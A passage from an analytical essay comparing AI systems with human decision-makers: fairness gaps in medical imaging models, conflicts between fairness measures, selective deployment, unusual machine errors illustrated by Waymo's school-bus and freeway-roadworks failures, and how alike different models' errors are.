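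The direction of this result is more convincing than its reported certainty. The p-values for the widened central chest run from about 10⁻⁹² to 10⁻²⁰⁶, which are implausibly small for a test on 666 images. The test probably treated 1,000 resamples of those images as if each were new evidence, which would make even a modest difference look certain.

On the Boston images, the model wrongly reported no findings more often for ill patients who were women, Black or aged 18 to 40, and the rate was higher still for Black women. It was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. A single threshold would produce this pattern if the model generally gave those groups lower scores, so part of the gap may be correctable.

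They tested 48 findings on the Spanish images. The gap between women and men was above five points for 31 findings, and the gap between the youngest and oldest adults was above 20 points for 45. The largest sex gap was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, with a stated margin of error of about two points. Only 102 images showed that finding, so the real margin is probably more than ten points. The number of findings with a gap is better evidence here than the size of any one gap.

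The threshold also affects the comparison. Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised sensitivity + specificity − 1 on separate images, and applied it to every group. This rule weights sensitivity and specificity equally, although a screening service would usually accept more false alarms to miss less disease. A lower threshold would reduce missed disease and might narrow the gaps. The radiologists worked at whatever balance between false alarms and missed disease they were used to. It would be fairer to set the model to raise as many false alarms as the radiologists did, and then compare how much disease each missed.

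Radiologists also wrote the answer key. If they tend to overlook the same sign of illness in women, those women will be listed as healthy in the key, and the radiologists being tested will appear as accurate for women as for men. Their accuracy may therefore differ more between groups than it appears to, but this can't explain why the model disagreed with the key more often for some groups than for others.

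The larger collections have a different weakness, because software extracted many of their labels from written reports. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes noise in labels made this way for the NIH images.

The researchers could predict patients' race from the model's internal data much more accurately than radiologists could from the same X-rays. The model may therefore use race as a shortcut, but this doesn't prove that it does. When the researchers included the patient's group in their question to the model, performance gaps between groups shrank for cloudy areas in the lungs but not for pneumonia.

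The study is good evidence that a model can match experts overall yet treat groups less equally than they do. It included only three radiologists and one main model, so it can't show that this is typical. In the study by Bissoto and colleagues, the model found 60% of the enlarged hearts in Black patients and 43% in white patients, so which group fares worse can differ from one model to another.

### Why fairness measures conflict

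That second model also shows that which group appears worse off can depend on the measure used. It missed less disease in Black patients than in white patients, but its specificity was lower for Black patients (89% against 94%), and so was its accuracy (83% against 87%).

A difference in base rates, the share of each group that has the condition, may explain this. Judging from the figures, roughly a fifth of the Black patients' images and a seventh of the white patients' showed an enlarged heart. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simulation in which a given score meant the same thing for two groups. The group with the higher base rate had more false positives and fewer false negatives at every shared threshold.

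No threshold can remove the conflict completely. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives it from an equation that holds for any yes-or-no decision:

False-positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × sensitivity

Here *p* is the base rate, and precision is the share of flagged people who really have the condition. If a test has 80% precision and 80% sensitivity in two groups with different base rates, the false-positive rates have to differ:

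| Out of 1,000 people | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the test finds the same share of ill people in each. But a healthy person in the first group is four times as likely to receive a false alarm. The developer could equalise the false-positive rates only by giving up equal precision or equal sensitivity. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that when base rates differ greatly, the difference in false-positive rates may become too large for some uses.

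The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, answered that Black and white defendants with a high-risk rating were equally likely to reoffend. Chouldechova analysed records of 6,150 defendants and found that both claims could be true. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, a rating that met Northpointe's standard had to produce unequal error rates.

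She also calculates how this affects the people concerned. If a high-risk rating adds a fixed penalty, the average extra penalty for a group's non-reoffenders is that penalty multiplied by the group's false-positive rate. With the rates in the table and a penalty of one year, non-reoffenders would serve an average of 0.20 extra years in one group and 0.05 in the other.

Which measure should take priority depends on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false-negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false-positive rates for detention, where a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended. A doctor who applies one threshold to a clinical score needs the score to mean the same thing for every group. But *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues on philosophical grounds against treating equal false-positive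 rates as a measure of fairness. One difficulty is that the rate depends on how risk is spread within a group, so it can differ between groups even when a judge applies the same standard to everyone.

Chouldechova's equation applies to human decisions as much as to a program's. Judges and radiologists who face groups with different base rates can't satisfy all these measures either, unless they make no errors. So failing one of them isn't enough to disqualify a model. An organisation has to choose the measure that fits the harm and compare the model with people on that measure.

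### What the comparison with people changes

Suppose people are right on 85% of cases from group A and 80% from group B, and two models are available. Both are right on 95% of group A. Model 84 is right on 84% of group B, and Model 76 is right on only 76%. If 800 of every 1,000 cases come from group A, the results are:

| Who decides | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Gap in points | Errors on A | Errors on B | All errors |
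|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85% | 80% | 5 | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Model 84 | 95% | 84% | 11 | 40 | 32 | 72 |
| Model 76 | 95% | 76% | 19 | 40 | 48 | 88 |

Model 84 more than doubles the gap but makes fewer errors in both groups. Model 76 also makes far fewer errors than people in total, but adds eight in group B. Four common moral principles judge them differently:

| Principle | Model 84 | Model 76 |
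|---|---|---|
| Equality: keep the gap small | Reject | Reject |
| Priority: give extra weight to the worse off | Accept | Depends on the weight |
| No group made worse | Accept | Reject |
| Total benefit: minimise all errors | Accept | Accept if A is large enough |

Replacing people with Model 76 brings a ten-point gain for group A and a four-point loss for group B, so it increases total benefit whenever group A makes up more than two-sevenths of cases (about 29%). Someone who gives priority to the worse off can also accept Model 76, because it prevents 80 errors in group A and adds eight in group B. They would reject it only if they thought an error in group B mattered more than ten times as much as one in group A, or if they cared only about the group that does worst.

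Equality is the only one of the four that counts against Model 84. The usual objection to equality is that it can justify levelling down, which is closing a gap by making some people worse off and nobody better off. A model that was right on 78% of cases in both groups would close the gap but be less accurate than people for both groups. This objection seems decisive for medical diagnosis, because a patient in group B gains nothing when a patient in group A is misdiagnosed.

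Equal accuracy across groups matters more when people compete for something. Suppose an employer has ten jobs to fill, and a model is much better than human judges at recognising strong candidates from group A but only slightly better for group B. The model can push strong candidates from group B below equally strong candidates from group A. Counting errors within each group won't reveal this harm, so the employer should compare how many qualified people from each group get jobs under the model and under human judgement.

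Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, to rate the fairness of hypothetical models for predicting cancer. When models trained separately on two races were equally accurate, respondents preferred a joint model that treated the races equally. When the separate models' accuracy differed by ten points, respondents tended to rate a joint model that kept the difference as fairer than one that gave both races the average accuracy.

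Respondents also tended to prefer keeping the difference in accuracy to raising the less accurately judged group to the higher level, which would have helped that group without harming anyone else. That preference is hard to defend on any of the four principles. Tong and colleagues suggest that respondents treated the first figures they saw as a reference point. The survey is therefore better evidence that baselines shape judgements of fairness than that large gaps are acceptable.

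"No group made worse" suits the question of replacement because it concerns what each group could lose by the change. It needs care, though, because a group's accuracy can rise while the errors that matter most increase. Suppose group B has 1,000 people, 100 of them ill, and human judges have 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. They miss 20 of the ill. A model that finds only 60 of the ill but clears 780 of the 900 healthy people has an accuracy of 84%, four points higher than the human judges, but misses 40 of the ill.

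The principle also depends on how finely an organisation divides the groups. Group B might gain on average while older women in group B lose. If every individual counts as a group, the principle forbids any model with Ω above zero, because somebody is worse off whenever the model gets a case wrong that a person would have got right. That would probably rule out every useful model. The organisation therefore has to choose the groups in advance and give reasons, such as a history of poor treatment or a medical reason to expect the model to fail. It should add a hidden group when a second set of data confirms that the model fails on it.

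### What to do about the group that loses

Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, describe three choices for a model that works badly for some patients: delay it for everybody, release it for everybody, or release it only for the groups it serves well. Delaying Model 76 protects group B but leaves group A with 80 avoidable errors in every 1,000 cases. Delaying Model 84 would harm both groups.

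If Model 76 decides for group A and people continue to decide for group B, accuracy is 95% for group A and 80% for group B. The gap is 15 points, and there are 80 errors per 1,000 cases. Compared with using Model 76 for everybody, this arrangement has a smaller gap, a better result for group B and fewer errors overall, so it is better under all four principles. It is still worse than Model 84, which makes 72 errors per 1,000 cases.

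Vandersluis and Savulescu defend such selective use with the example of a University of Cambridge program, trained on the records of almost a million women, that predicts how women with breast cancer will fare under different treatments. The disease is about 100 times less common in men and differs between the sexes, so the Cambridge researchers left men out. This leaves men no worse off than under their existing care, whereas a program built on very little male data might have recommended the wrong treatment for them.

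Skin cancer is a harder case, because dark-skinned patients have suffered injustice in medicine. Google's skin app DermAssist drew on a model that had only 46 samples of the darkest skin type among its 16,530 training samples, and one among its 4,146 validation samples. No public data show how well the app works for these patients, so Vandersluis and Savulescu consider a hypothetical version that helps light-skinned people and harms dark-skinned people. They argue for offering it only to light-skinned people, while providing extra services for dark-skinned people and urgently collecting the missing data.

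An obvious objection is that this resembles turning people away from an emergency room because of their skin colour. They answer that a hospital can end that exclusion by deciding to, whereas nobody can decide to have an accurate program when the necessary data don't exist. They concede that the distinction isn't sharp, since the data may be missing because nobody made an effort to reach those patients, and that Google, unlike the Cambridge researchers, could presumably afford to collect more. The reply therefore holds only while the developer is really trying to close the gap. Once most customers have a working product, there is less commercial pressure to do so, and a regulator would need to set a deadline.

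*Generalization*, a paper on clinical AI, adds that repeatedly sending the same marginalised groups elsewhere could perpetuate injustice, particularly if the groups are defined socially rather than biologically. The groups can also be hard to separate, because skin tone varies continuously and many people belong to more than one group.

Changing the threshold for one group avoids excluding anyone, and medicine already does this without AI. *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* (Abdulrahman and Trengove, 2025) discusses a bowel cancer test that measures blood in stool and detects fewer cancers in women. England refers anyone above 120 micrograms per gram for further investigation. Sweden uses 80 for men and 40 for women, which has made detection more equal but sends more women for examinations that find nothing. Raising the men's threshold could also narrow the gap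 by missing more cancers in men, which Abdulrahman and Trengove reject as levelling down.

They recommend separate thresholds when a group suffers from underdiagnosis, the follow-up examination carries little risk and a clinician checks the result. Breast screening fits these conditions fairly well. Detention does not, because the false positives go to jail. (Abdulrahman, Trengove and Vandersluis all list the AI unit of the drug company GSK as an employer, which may incline them towards solutions that keep models in use.)

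Changing a group's threshold only exchanges one kind of error for another. It works best when the model ranks patients equally well in both groups but gives one group lower scores. If the model can't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones in one group, a lower threshold will find more disease there only by flagging many healthy people. In tests by Roy and colleagues, separate thresholds narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 runs. Recalibration, which adjusts scores so that a stated risk of 20% means 20% in every group, narrowed it in only 19. The data were synthetic, so these figures don't predict results in a hospital.

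Human review of the affected group can lower accuracy, even though it seems like the safest remedy. Giving group B back to people raises accuracy from 76% to 80% with Model 76 but lowers it from 84% to 80% with Model 84, although Model 84 is worse on group B than on group A. A gap between groups therefore doesn't show that people would do better on the worse one. Bissoto and colleagues recommend specialist review for their worst clusters but didn't measure how specialists perform on them. People have plenty of room to improve on a sensitivity of 10%, but where the gap is smaller they may not do better than the model.

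Review also takes staff time, and the human service may change once the model is in use. A hospital that lets a model read most X-rays could give radiologists more time for the remaining patients, or it could employ fewer radiologists and leave those patients waiting longer. The 80% figure for group B measures human performance under the old arrangement, so the hospital has to keep measuring that performance under the new one.

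A lighter remedy is to release the model with a warning. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a warning like the leaflet in a packet of medicine, with results for each group and a note of which groups were scarce in the training data. In one of the paper's tests, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care scored 0.62 for white patients, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women on a measure that combines precision and sensitivity.

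The measure behind these scores tends to fall when the outcome is rarer, and 9% of the Black patients died, against 13% of all patients. On a measure that doesn't depend on the death rate in this way, the scores were much closer, at 0.89 for white patients and 0.86 for Black patients. A leaflet that gave only the first set of scores would exaggerate the difference. Roller and colleagues insist that being open about a gap doesn't replace reducing it. A leaflet also helps only if a clinician reads it and can act on it, so it offers little protection when the model decides alone.

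### When nobody has measured the human gap

Defenders of a model often object that testing its performance across groups holds it to a standard that people have never had to meet. A developer can run a model on thousands of old cases and publish every gap between groups, which some laws now require. Few hospitals or employers have comparable figures for their own staff. If a gap is enough to stop the model, decisions stay with people whose own gap is unmeasured and perhaps larger.

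Existing practice gives this objection some support. Roy and colleagues cite a study of pulse oximeters, clips that measure blood oxygen through the skin. In that study, the devices missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. The bowel cancer test, which used no AI, also detected fewer cancers in women. Both examples show that large gaps between groups can persist in ordinary care for years, though neither shows how biased doctors' own judgement is.

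However, a lack of figures on human performance doesn't prove that people do worse. In the chest X-ray study, the radiologists had smaller gaps between groups than the model did. An organisation that assumed its staff were at least as biased as its model could easily have got that case wrong.

Critics of the human baseline worry that if people have treated a group badly for decades, "no worse than people" is a very low standard. As in Lipton's policing example, the comparison shows only whether replacement would make things worse. An organisation that could cheaply build a better model for group B has a reason to do so even if its current model already outperforms its staff.

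An organisation can measure the gap in human performance between groups by having staff judge cases without seeing the model's answers, as it would to track Ω and R. This is slow because the organisation needs enough cases from every small group, though using the same cases for staff and model reduces the number needed. It should start before the model takes over, because afterwards few people may still make the decision unaided.

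## Should mistakes no competent person would make count for more?

Many people object to a model because some of its errors are bizarre. *The Relevance of Non-Human Errors in Machine Learning* (Baeza-Yates and Estévez-Almenzar, 2022) formalised the idea of a non-human error, a mistake that a competent person doing the same task would almost never make. A typical example is confidently calling a cat a dog.

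The best way to identify mistakes no competent person would make is to show competent people the cases a model got wrong. By that test, most of the false matches in the face recognition study by Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues were such mistakes, since ordinary internet users rejected nearly all of them.

Non-human errors are easy to confuse with severe ones, but an error can be either without being the other:

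| | Usually does little harm | Can do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Competent people make it too | Mistaking a husky for a malamute | Missing a faint melanoma |
| Competent people almost never make it | Calling a cat a dog | Driving at speed through cones into roadworks |

In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) group errors that people would not make with errors that could do serious harm. They count any confusion of a harmless skin lesion with a malignant one as non-human, though they acknowledge that people make some of these errors. They also give the example of an Uber test car that failed to recognise a woman crossing the road with a bicycle at night. Human drivers hit people in the dark too, so whether that error was non-human depends on whether an attentive driver would have recognised her.

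### How severity can reverse a ranking

The skin lesion results show why severity needs its own measure. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates started with a model that sorts lesions into seven diagnoses, four harmless and three malignant. They added a program that uses the model's probabilities to predict whether each answer is wrong, and a second that predicts whether the error crosses the line between harmless and malignant. If both say yes, the system switches to the likeliest diagnosis on the other side of that line. On 1,512 test images, the errors changed as follows:

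| | Original model | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless lesion called malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Malignant lesion called harmless | 67 | 70 |
| Wrong diagnosis on the right side of the line | 94 | 105 |
| All errors | 314 | 250 |

The corrected system makes a fifth fewer errors, and the paper reports a 34% fall in dangerous ones. But the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms, and the system missed three more cancers than before.

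Suppose a missed cancer does as much harm as 50 false alarms, the ratio mentioned earlier for melanoma, and errors on the right side of the line do none. The original model then causes 67 × 50 + 153 = 3,503 units of harm, and the corrected one causes 70 × 50 + 75 = 3,575, so the corrected model is slightly worse even though it makes fewer errors. The ranking changes at a ratio of 26, because the correction removes 78 false alarms but adds three missed cancers.

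Three cancers are too few to show that the method generally misses more of them, and on prostate tissue the same method cut missed cancers from 136 to 115. But the example does show that a label such as "dangerous" or "non-human" can hide the error that matters most.

### The case for extra weight

A mistake no competent person would make can be more worrying than an ordinary one that does the same harm. Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that institutions have had a long time to prepare for human mistakes. Hospital staff mark the correct limb before an operation and count the instruments to make sure none stay inside the patient. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. These safeguards rely on people failing in familiar ways, and they may not catch other kinds of failure. For example,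 a plastic cone can't stop a car, so it protects road workers only if drivers recognise it and keep out.

People also protect themselves by predicting what others will do. A child who sees a car stop for a school bus will expect the car to stay stopped. If it moves off, the child may be in more danger than if it had never slowed down.

A strange error may also reveal a missing ability. An accountant who misapplies an obscure tax rule may still be good at the job, but one who forgot what money is would make a client doubt every figure. Schneier and Sanders worry about this kind of lapse when businesses rely on language models. But a strange error is weaker evidence of general incompetence in a model than in a person, because a model's abilities don't have to come in the same combinations. A self-driving car that can't recognise a closed lane may still be excellent at avoiding pedestrians,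 so its error is strong evidence about how it will handle other closed lanes but much weaker evidence about the rest of its driving.

Trust is a more practical concern. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates cite research in which people reacted more negatively to unnatural mistakes than to ordinary ones. If unnatural mistakes make passengers leave self-driving cars for more dangerous human drivers, a developer has a good reason to fix those mistakes first. *More Than Accuracy* (2020) suggests designing a system's errors to be plausible, though it leaves open whether plausible errors are preferable.

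When people check a model's output, plausible errors could do more harm than absurd ones. A reviewer will immediately notice a claim that cabbages eat goats, but may overlook a wrong number that is believable. Schneier and Sanders suggest penalising models more heavily in training for mistakes that people find unintelligible. That might remove the errors reviewers catch most easily and leave the ones they tend to miss. So a mistake no competent person would make may deserve less weight than an ordinary one if someone reviews the answer in time, and more if the model acts alone.

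### What refusing a safer system would cost

The main argument against giving these mistakes extra weight is that a strange cause doesn't make an injury worse. If a model causes fewer injuries than people do, rejecting it because its errors are bizarre means accepting more injuries from familiar human errors.

Giving extra weight to mistakes no competent person would make can also count the same harm twice. If a driverless car drives past cones into roadworks and hits a worker, the crash figures already include the injury. Extra weight makes sense only for harm that the figures don't yet capture, because it is rare or because the system is entering a new setting.

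Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provides the best figures for testing this argument. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The comparison works like this:

1. Waymo counts its crashes from the reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, requires from operators of driverless cars. It uses police reports to identify those in which anyone was seriously injured or killed, inside or outside the car and regardless of fault.
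2. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways.
3. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because crash rates are generally higher in denser parts of a city.
4. It divides the number of vehicles in crashes by the miles driven. A crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

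The resulting rates are 0.01 serious crashes per million miles for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers. Waymo puts the difference at 55 crashes, which implies about three for its own cars and 58 for human drivers. With only about three crashes to go on, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. The results for more common crashes are more certain: Waymo had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury and 93% fewer injuring a pedestrian.

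The figures for serious crashes don't adjust for the many crashes that human drivers fail to report to the police, which favours people. Other parts of the method favour Waymo. When Waymo can't obtain a police report in time, it lists the severity as unknown, which could leave out a serious crash. Its cars also sometimes travel with nobody inside to be hurt. But crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82% as well, so empty cars can't explain most of the reduction.

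Waymo's 95% figure comes from comparing its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo says it can't calculate a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The figure therefore doesn't show how its cars compare with the competent and careful driver that the British government has proposed as a standard. Waymo also doesn't report deaths separately, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a reliable comparison.

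Even with these limits, if all three of Waymo's serious crashes came from mistakes no competent person would make, someone would have to consider each one more than 19 times as bad as a serious crash by a human driver to prefer human drivers. None of the arguments for counting such mistakes more heavily comes close to justifying that much weight for harm that has already been measured.

### Are models' errors random and free of doubt?

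Strange errors would be harder to accept if nobody could predict them. Schneier and Sanders claimed in January 2025 that language models' mistakes come at seemingly random times and don't cluster around particular topics, and that a model is as confident when wrong as when right. If so, an organisation couldn't avoid giving a model the cases it gets wrong.

Later evidence contradicts the strong form of both claims. In the 2025 study of the Spelling Bee puzzle, language models tended to miss the words that people found hard, which wouldn't happen if their mistakes were spread evenly. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the models' confidence predicted their mistakes weakly, but better than chance.

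Low confidence can also warn of errors in image models. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates tested a simple rule that flags an image if the model's highest probability is below a threshold based on its average. Their figures imply that the rule flagged about a third of the images and caught roughly 76% of the errors on pets, 72% on skin lesions and 54% on prostate tissue. Flagging a random third would have caught about a third of them. About half of the flagged answers were correct, so checking them all would take a lot of work. The errors the rule missed, a quarter or more of the total, were those the model made with higher confidence. In face recognition, Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues found that the machine's similarity score could help predict its errors.

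Whether an error is random or systematic determines which safeguards work against it. Schneier and Sanders recommend asking a language model the same question several times in different words and combining the answers. If a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time at random, the majority of three answers will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If instead the model always gets the same 10% of questions wrong, asking again won't help, but an organisation that can identify those questions can give them to a person. So even a very strange error can be easy to guard against if it keeps happening in the same circumstances.

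Waymo's recent troubles are mostly of this systematic kind.

### The school-bus failures

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a school bus but then drove on too early. Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), traces this to a single software release dated 20 August. Waymo had already programmed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car out of the way.

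Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. Austin's school district had counted 19 violations by then. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), a message from NHTSA to Waymo, says the district had asked the company to stop driving at the times when children were getting on and off buses. The safety researcher Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo refused.

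People pass school buses illegally too. School Transportation News reports that Austin's school district records a little over 7,000 violations a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before it installed cameras on its buses. Waymo's cars are a small share of the city's traffic, so a fair comparison with human drivers would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. The counts do show that people often commit the same violation, but the cause in Waymo's case was unusual, since few people would stop for a school bus and then pass it in order to be helpful.

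Another violation, on 12 January 2026, involved several human errors. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children in Austin. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. After a fourth vehicle had passed, the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, and the vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, without a crash.

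The software had stopped correctly and signalled its uncertainty, but the remote assistant who was supposed to resolve it gave the wrong answer. Most of the other drivers didn't even stop. Counting this as a non-human error because a driverless car committed the violation would be misleading. It was still a failure of Waymo's service, which includes the remote assistants. A software update that taught cars to wait for buses wouldn't necessarily fix the problem, since an assistant could still tell them to go.

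Driving past the buses hurt nobody, but a collision later that month caused minor injuries. On 23 January, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that she had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between vehicles. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before it hit her. The investigation is still open, but a careful person could plausibly have had the same accident, which makes it less strange than driving past the buses.

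The recall didn't end the school-bus problem. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the violations it was examining had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

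### Driving into roadworks

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. According to its filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway roadworks in Phoenix six times in April 2026, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

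Waymo stopped its freeway service, updated the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software was supposed to recognise roadworks better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be driving through them.

In early November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from all the state's freeways, starting on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo said the Route 101 events caused no injuries or collisions.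 It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but kept operating on surface streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week.

### What the freeway ban shows

The ban doesn't contradict the 95% figure, because that figure excludes freeways. A similar figure for freeways would take a long time to produce. Even if human drivers have serious crashes on freeways as rarely as on surface streets, Waymo would need about 14 million freeway miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Until then, regulators have to judge the risk from how the cars behave.

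A car that enters roadworks at freeway speed could easily kill someone, and Waymo's cars had done this repeatedly. They run the same software, so several could make the same mistake on the same day. The DMV could reach its decision for these reasons, without giving strange errors any extra weight. A person who kept driving through cones could also lose their licence before hurting anyone.

Driverless taxis have made strange errors on surface streets too. A CNN analysis from June, carried by Scripps News, found hundreds of incidents in which they allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, including driving into oncoming traffic and active crime scenes. Waymo called the incidents largely isolated. In May 2026, it also recalled cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road without stopping (NHTSA, 2026), and it paused service in Georgia and Texas. But crash data from hundreds of millions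 of miles on surface streets show how much harm all of Waymo's errors cause together, and since there is no such evidence for freeways, regulators can learn much more from a repeated strange error there.

The ban was also possible because the failures were predictable, so regulators could name the setting where they happened and leave the rest of the service running. If the same number of dangerous errors had occurred at random on every kind of road, regulators would have had to either accept the risk everywhere or stop the cars altogether. Austin's request to keep Waymo's cars away from school buses at certain times was limited in the same way, and the company would have lost a few hours of business a day.

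Restrictions like these have downsides that are hard to see. Some passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will now go with a human driver, and nobody has shown which is safer there. The case for the ban is strongest if it is temporary and Waymo can end it by producing evidence. A report that engineers have found the cause and updated the software should not be enough, because Waymo had already done that for both the school buses and the roadworks, and both kinds of violation happened again.

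## What changes when one model replaces many different people?

Suppose five reviewers check every case, and each misses 10% of the faulty ones. If their misses are independent, all five miss the same fault only once in 100,000 (0.1⁵). An organisation then replaces them with a model that also misses 10%. The model gives the same answer every time, so running it five times still misses one fault in ten. Testing the model against any one reviewer would not have revealed this difference, because each misses 10% on its own.

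The loss comes from removing the differences between the reviewers. Its size depends on how independent their errors were.

### How independent are people?

People's errors overlap a lot. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch mammograms that two radiologists had read separately. Doctors eventually diagnosed 866 cancers. The first radiologist found 616 and missed 250. An equally skilled second radiologist whose misses were unrelated to the first's would have found about 71% of those 250, but the actual second radiologists found 82, or 33%. Some of the 250 were diagnosed only between screening rounds and may not have been visible to any radiologist, so the comparison probably overstates how much the radiologists' errors overlapped.

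The second reader was still valuable, because the first reader alone missed 29% of the cancers and the pair missed 19%. A model that missed 25% would beat the first reader in a direct comparison, but a service that replaced both readers with it would find nearly 50 fewer cancers than the pair did.

Other studies also find that people's errors are far from independent. In the cancer diagnosis experiment of *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time on average. Their majority vote was right 70.5% of the time, but it would have been right 75.6% of the time if their errors had been independent. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared two dermatologists with two models on 656 images of skin lesions. The dermatologists' successes and failures coincided more than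 the models' did.

The models' shared failures were less evenly spread across skin tones, though. Both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected by chance on the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. The overlap between the dermatologists' failures didn't vary significantly with skin tone. The pattern is worth checking for elsewhere, but it can't be assumed from only two models and two dermatologists.

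### Do different models make different mistakes?

An organisation that buys models from several companies to keep some variety may still find that they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of 71 models that had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions for the public leaderboard Helm. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies and, where they had the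 data, shared designs.

Random choice sets a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would also choose the same answer more than a third of the time when both were wrong. Faulty answer keys could contribute to the rise in shared errors with accuracy, since accurate models will agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong.

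Error consistency (κ) ignores which wrong answer each judge gives. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended it into a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. CAPA keeps the formula for κ but defines its two terms differently:

- Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer if each picks at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options.
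- Expected agreement is what two unrelated models would reach if they gave the right answers the same average probability as the real ones do, and spread the rest evenly over the wrong answers.

Suppose two fully confident models are right on the same 80% of four-option questions and wrong on the other 20%. Their error consistency is 1, regardless of which wrong answers they choose. Their CAPA is 1 if they always choose the same wrong answer, but 0.42 if they always choose different ones.

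With probabilities, two models leaning 51% to 49% in opposite directions also don't count as completely opposed. A drawback is that two identical models score below 1 when they are unsure, because their random picks would sometimes differ. A pair of models can therefore score as more alike simply because both are more confident.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Similarity, as measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy on both tests. Other measures of similarity showed consistent trends, so the models' confidence probably doesn't fully explain the rise. Harder questions made the models only slightly more alike.

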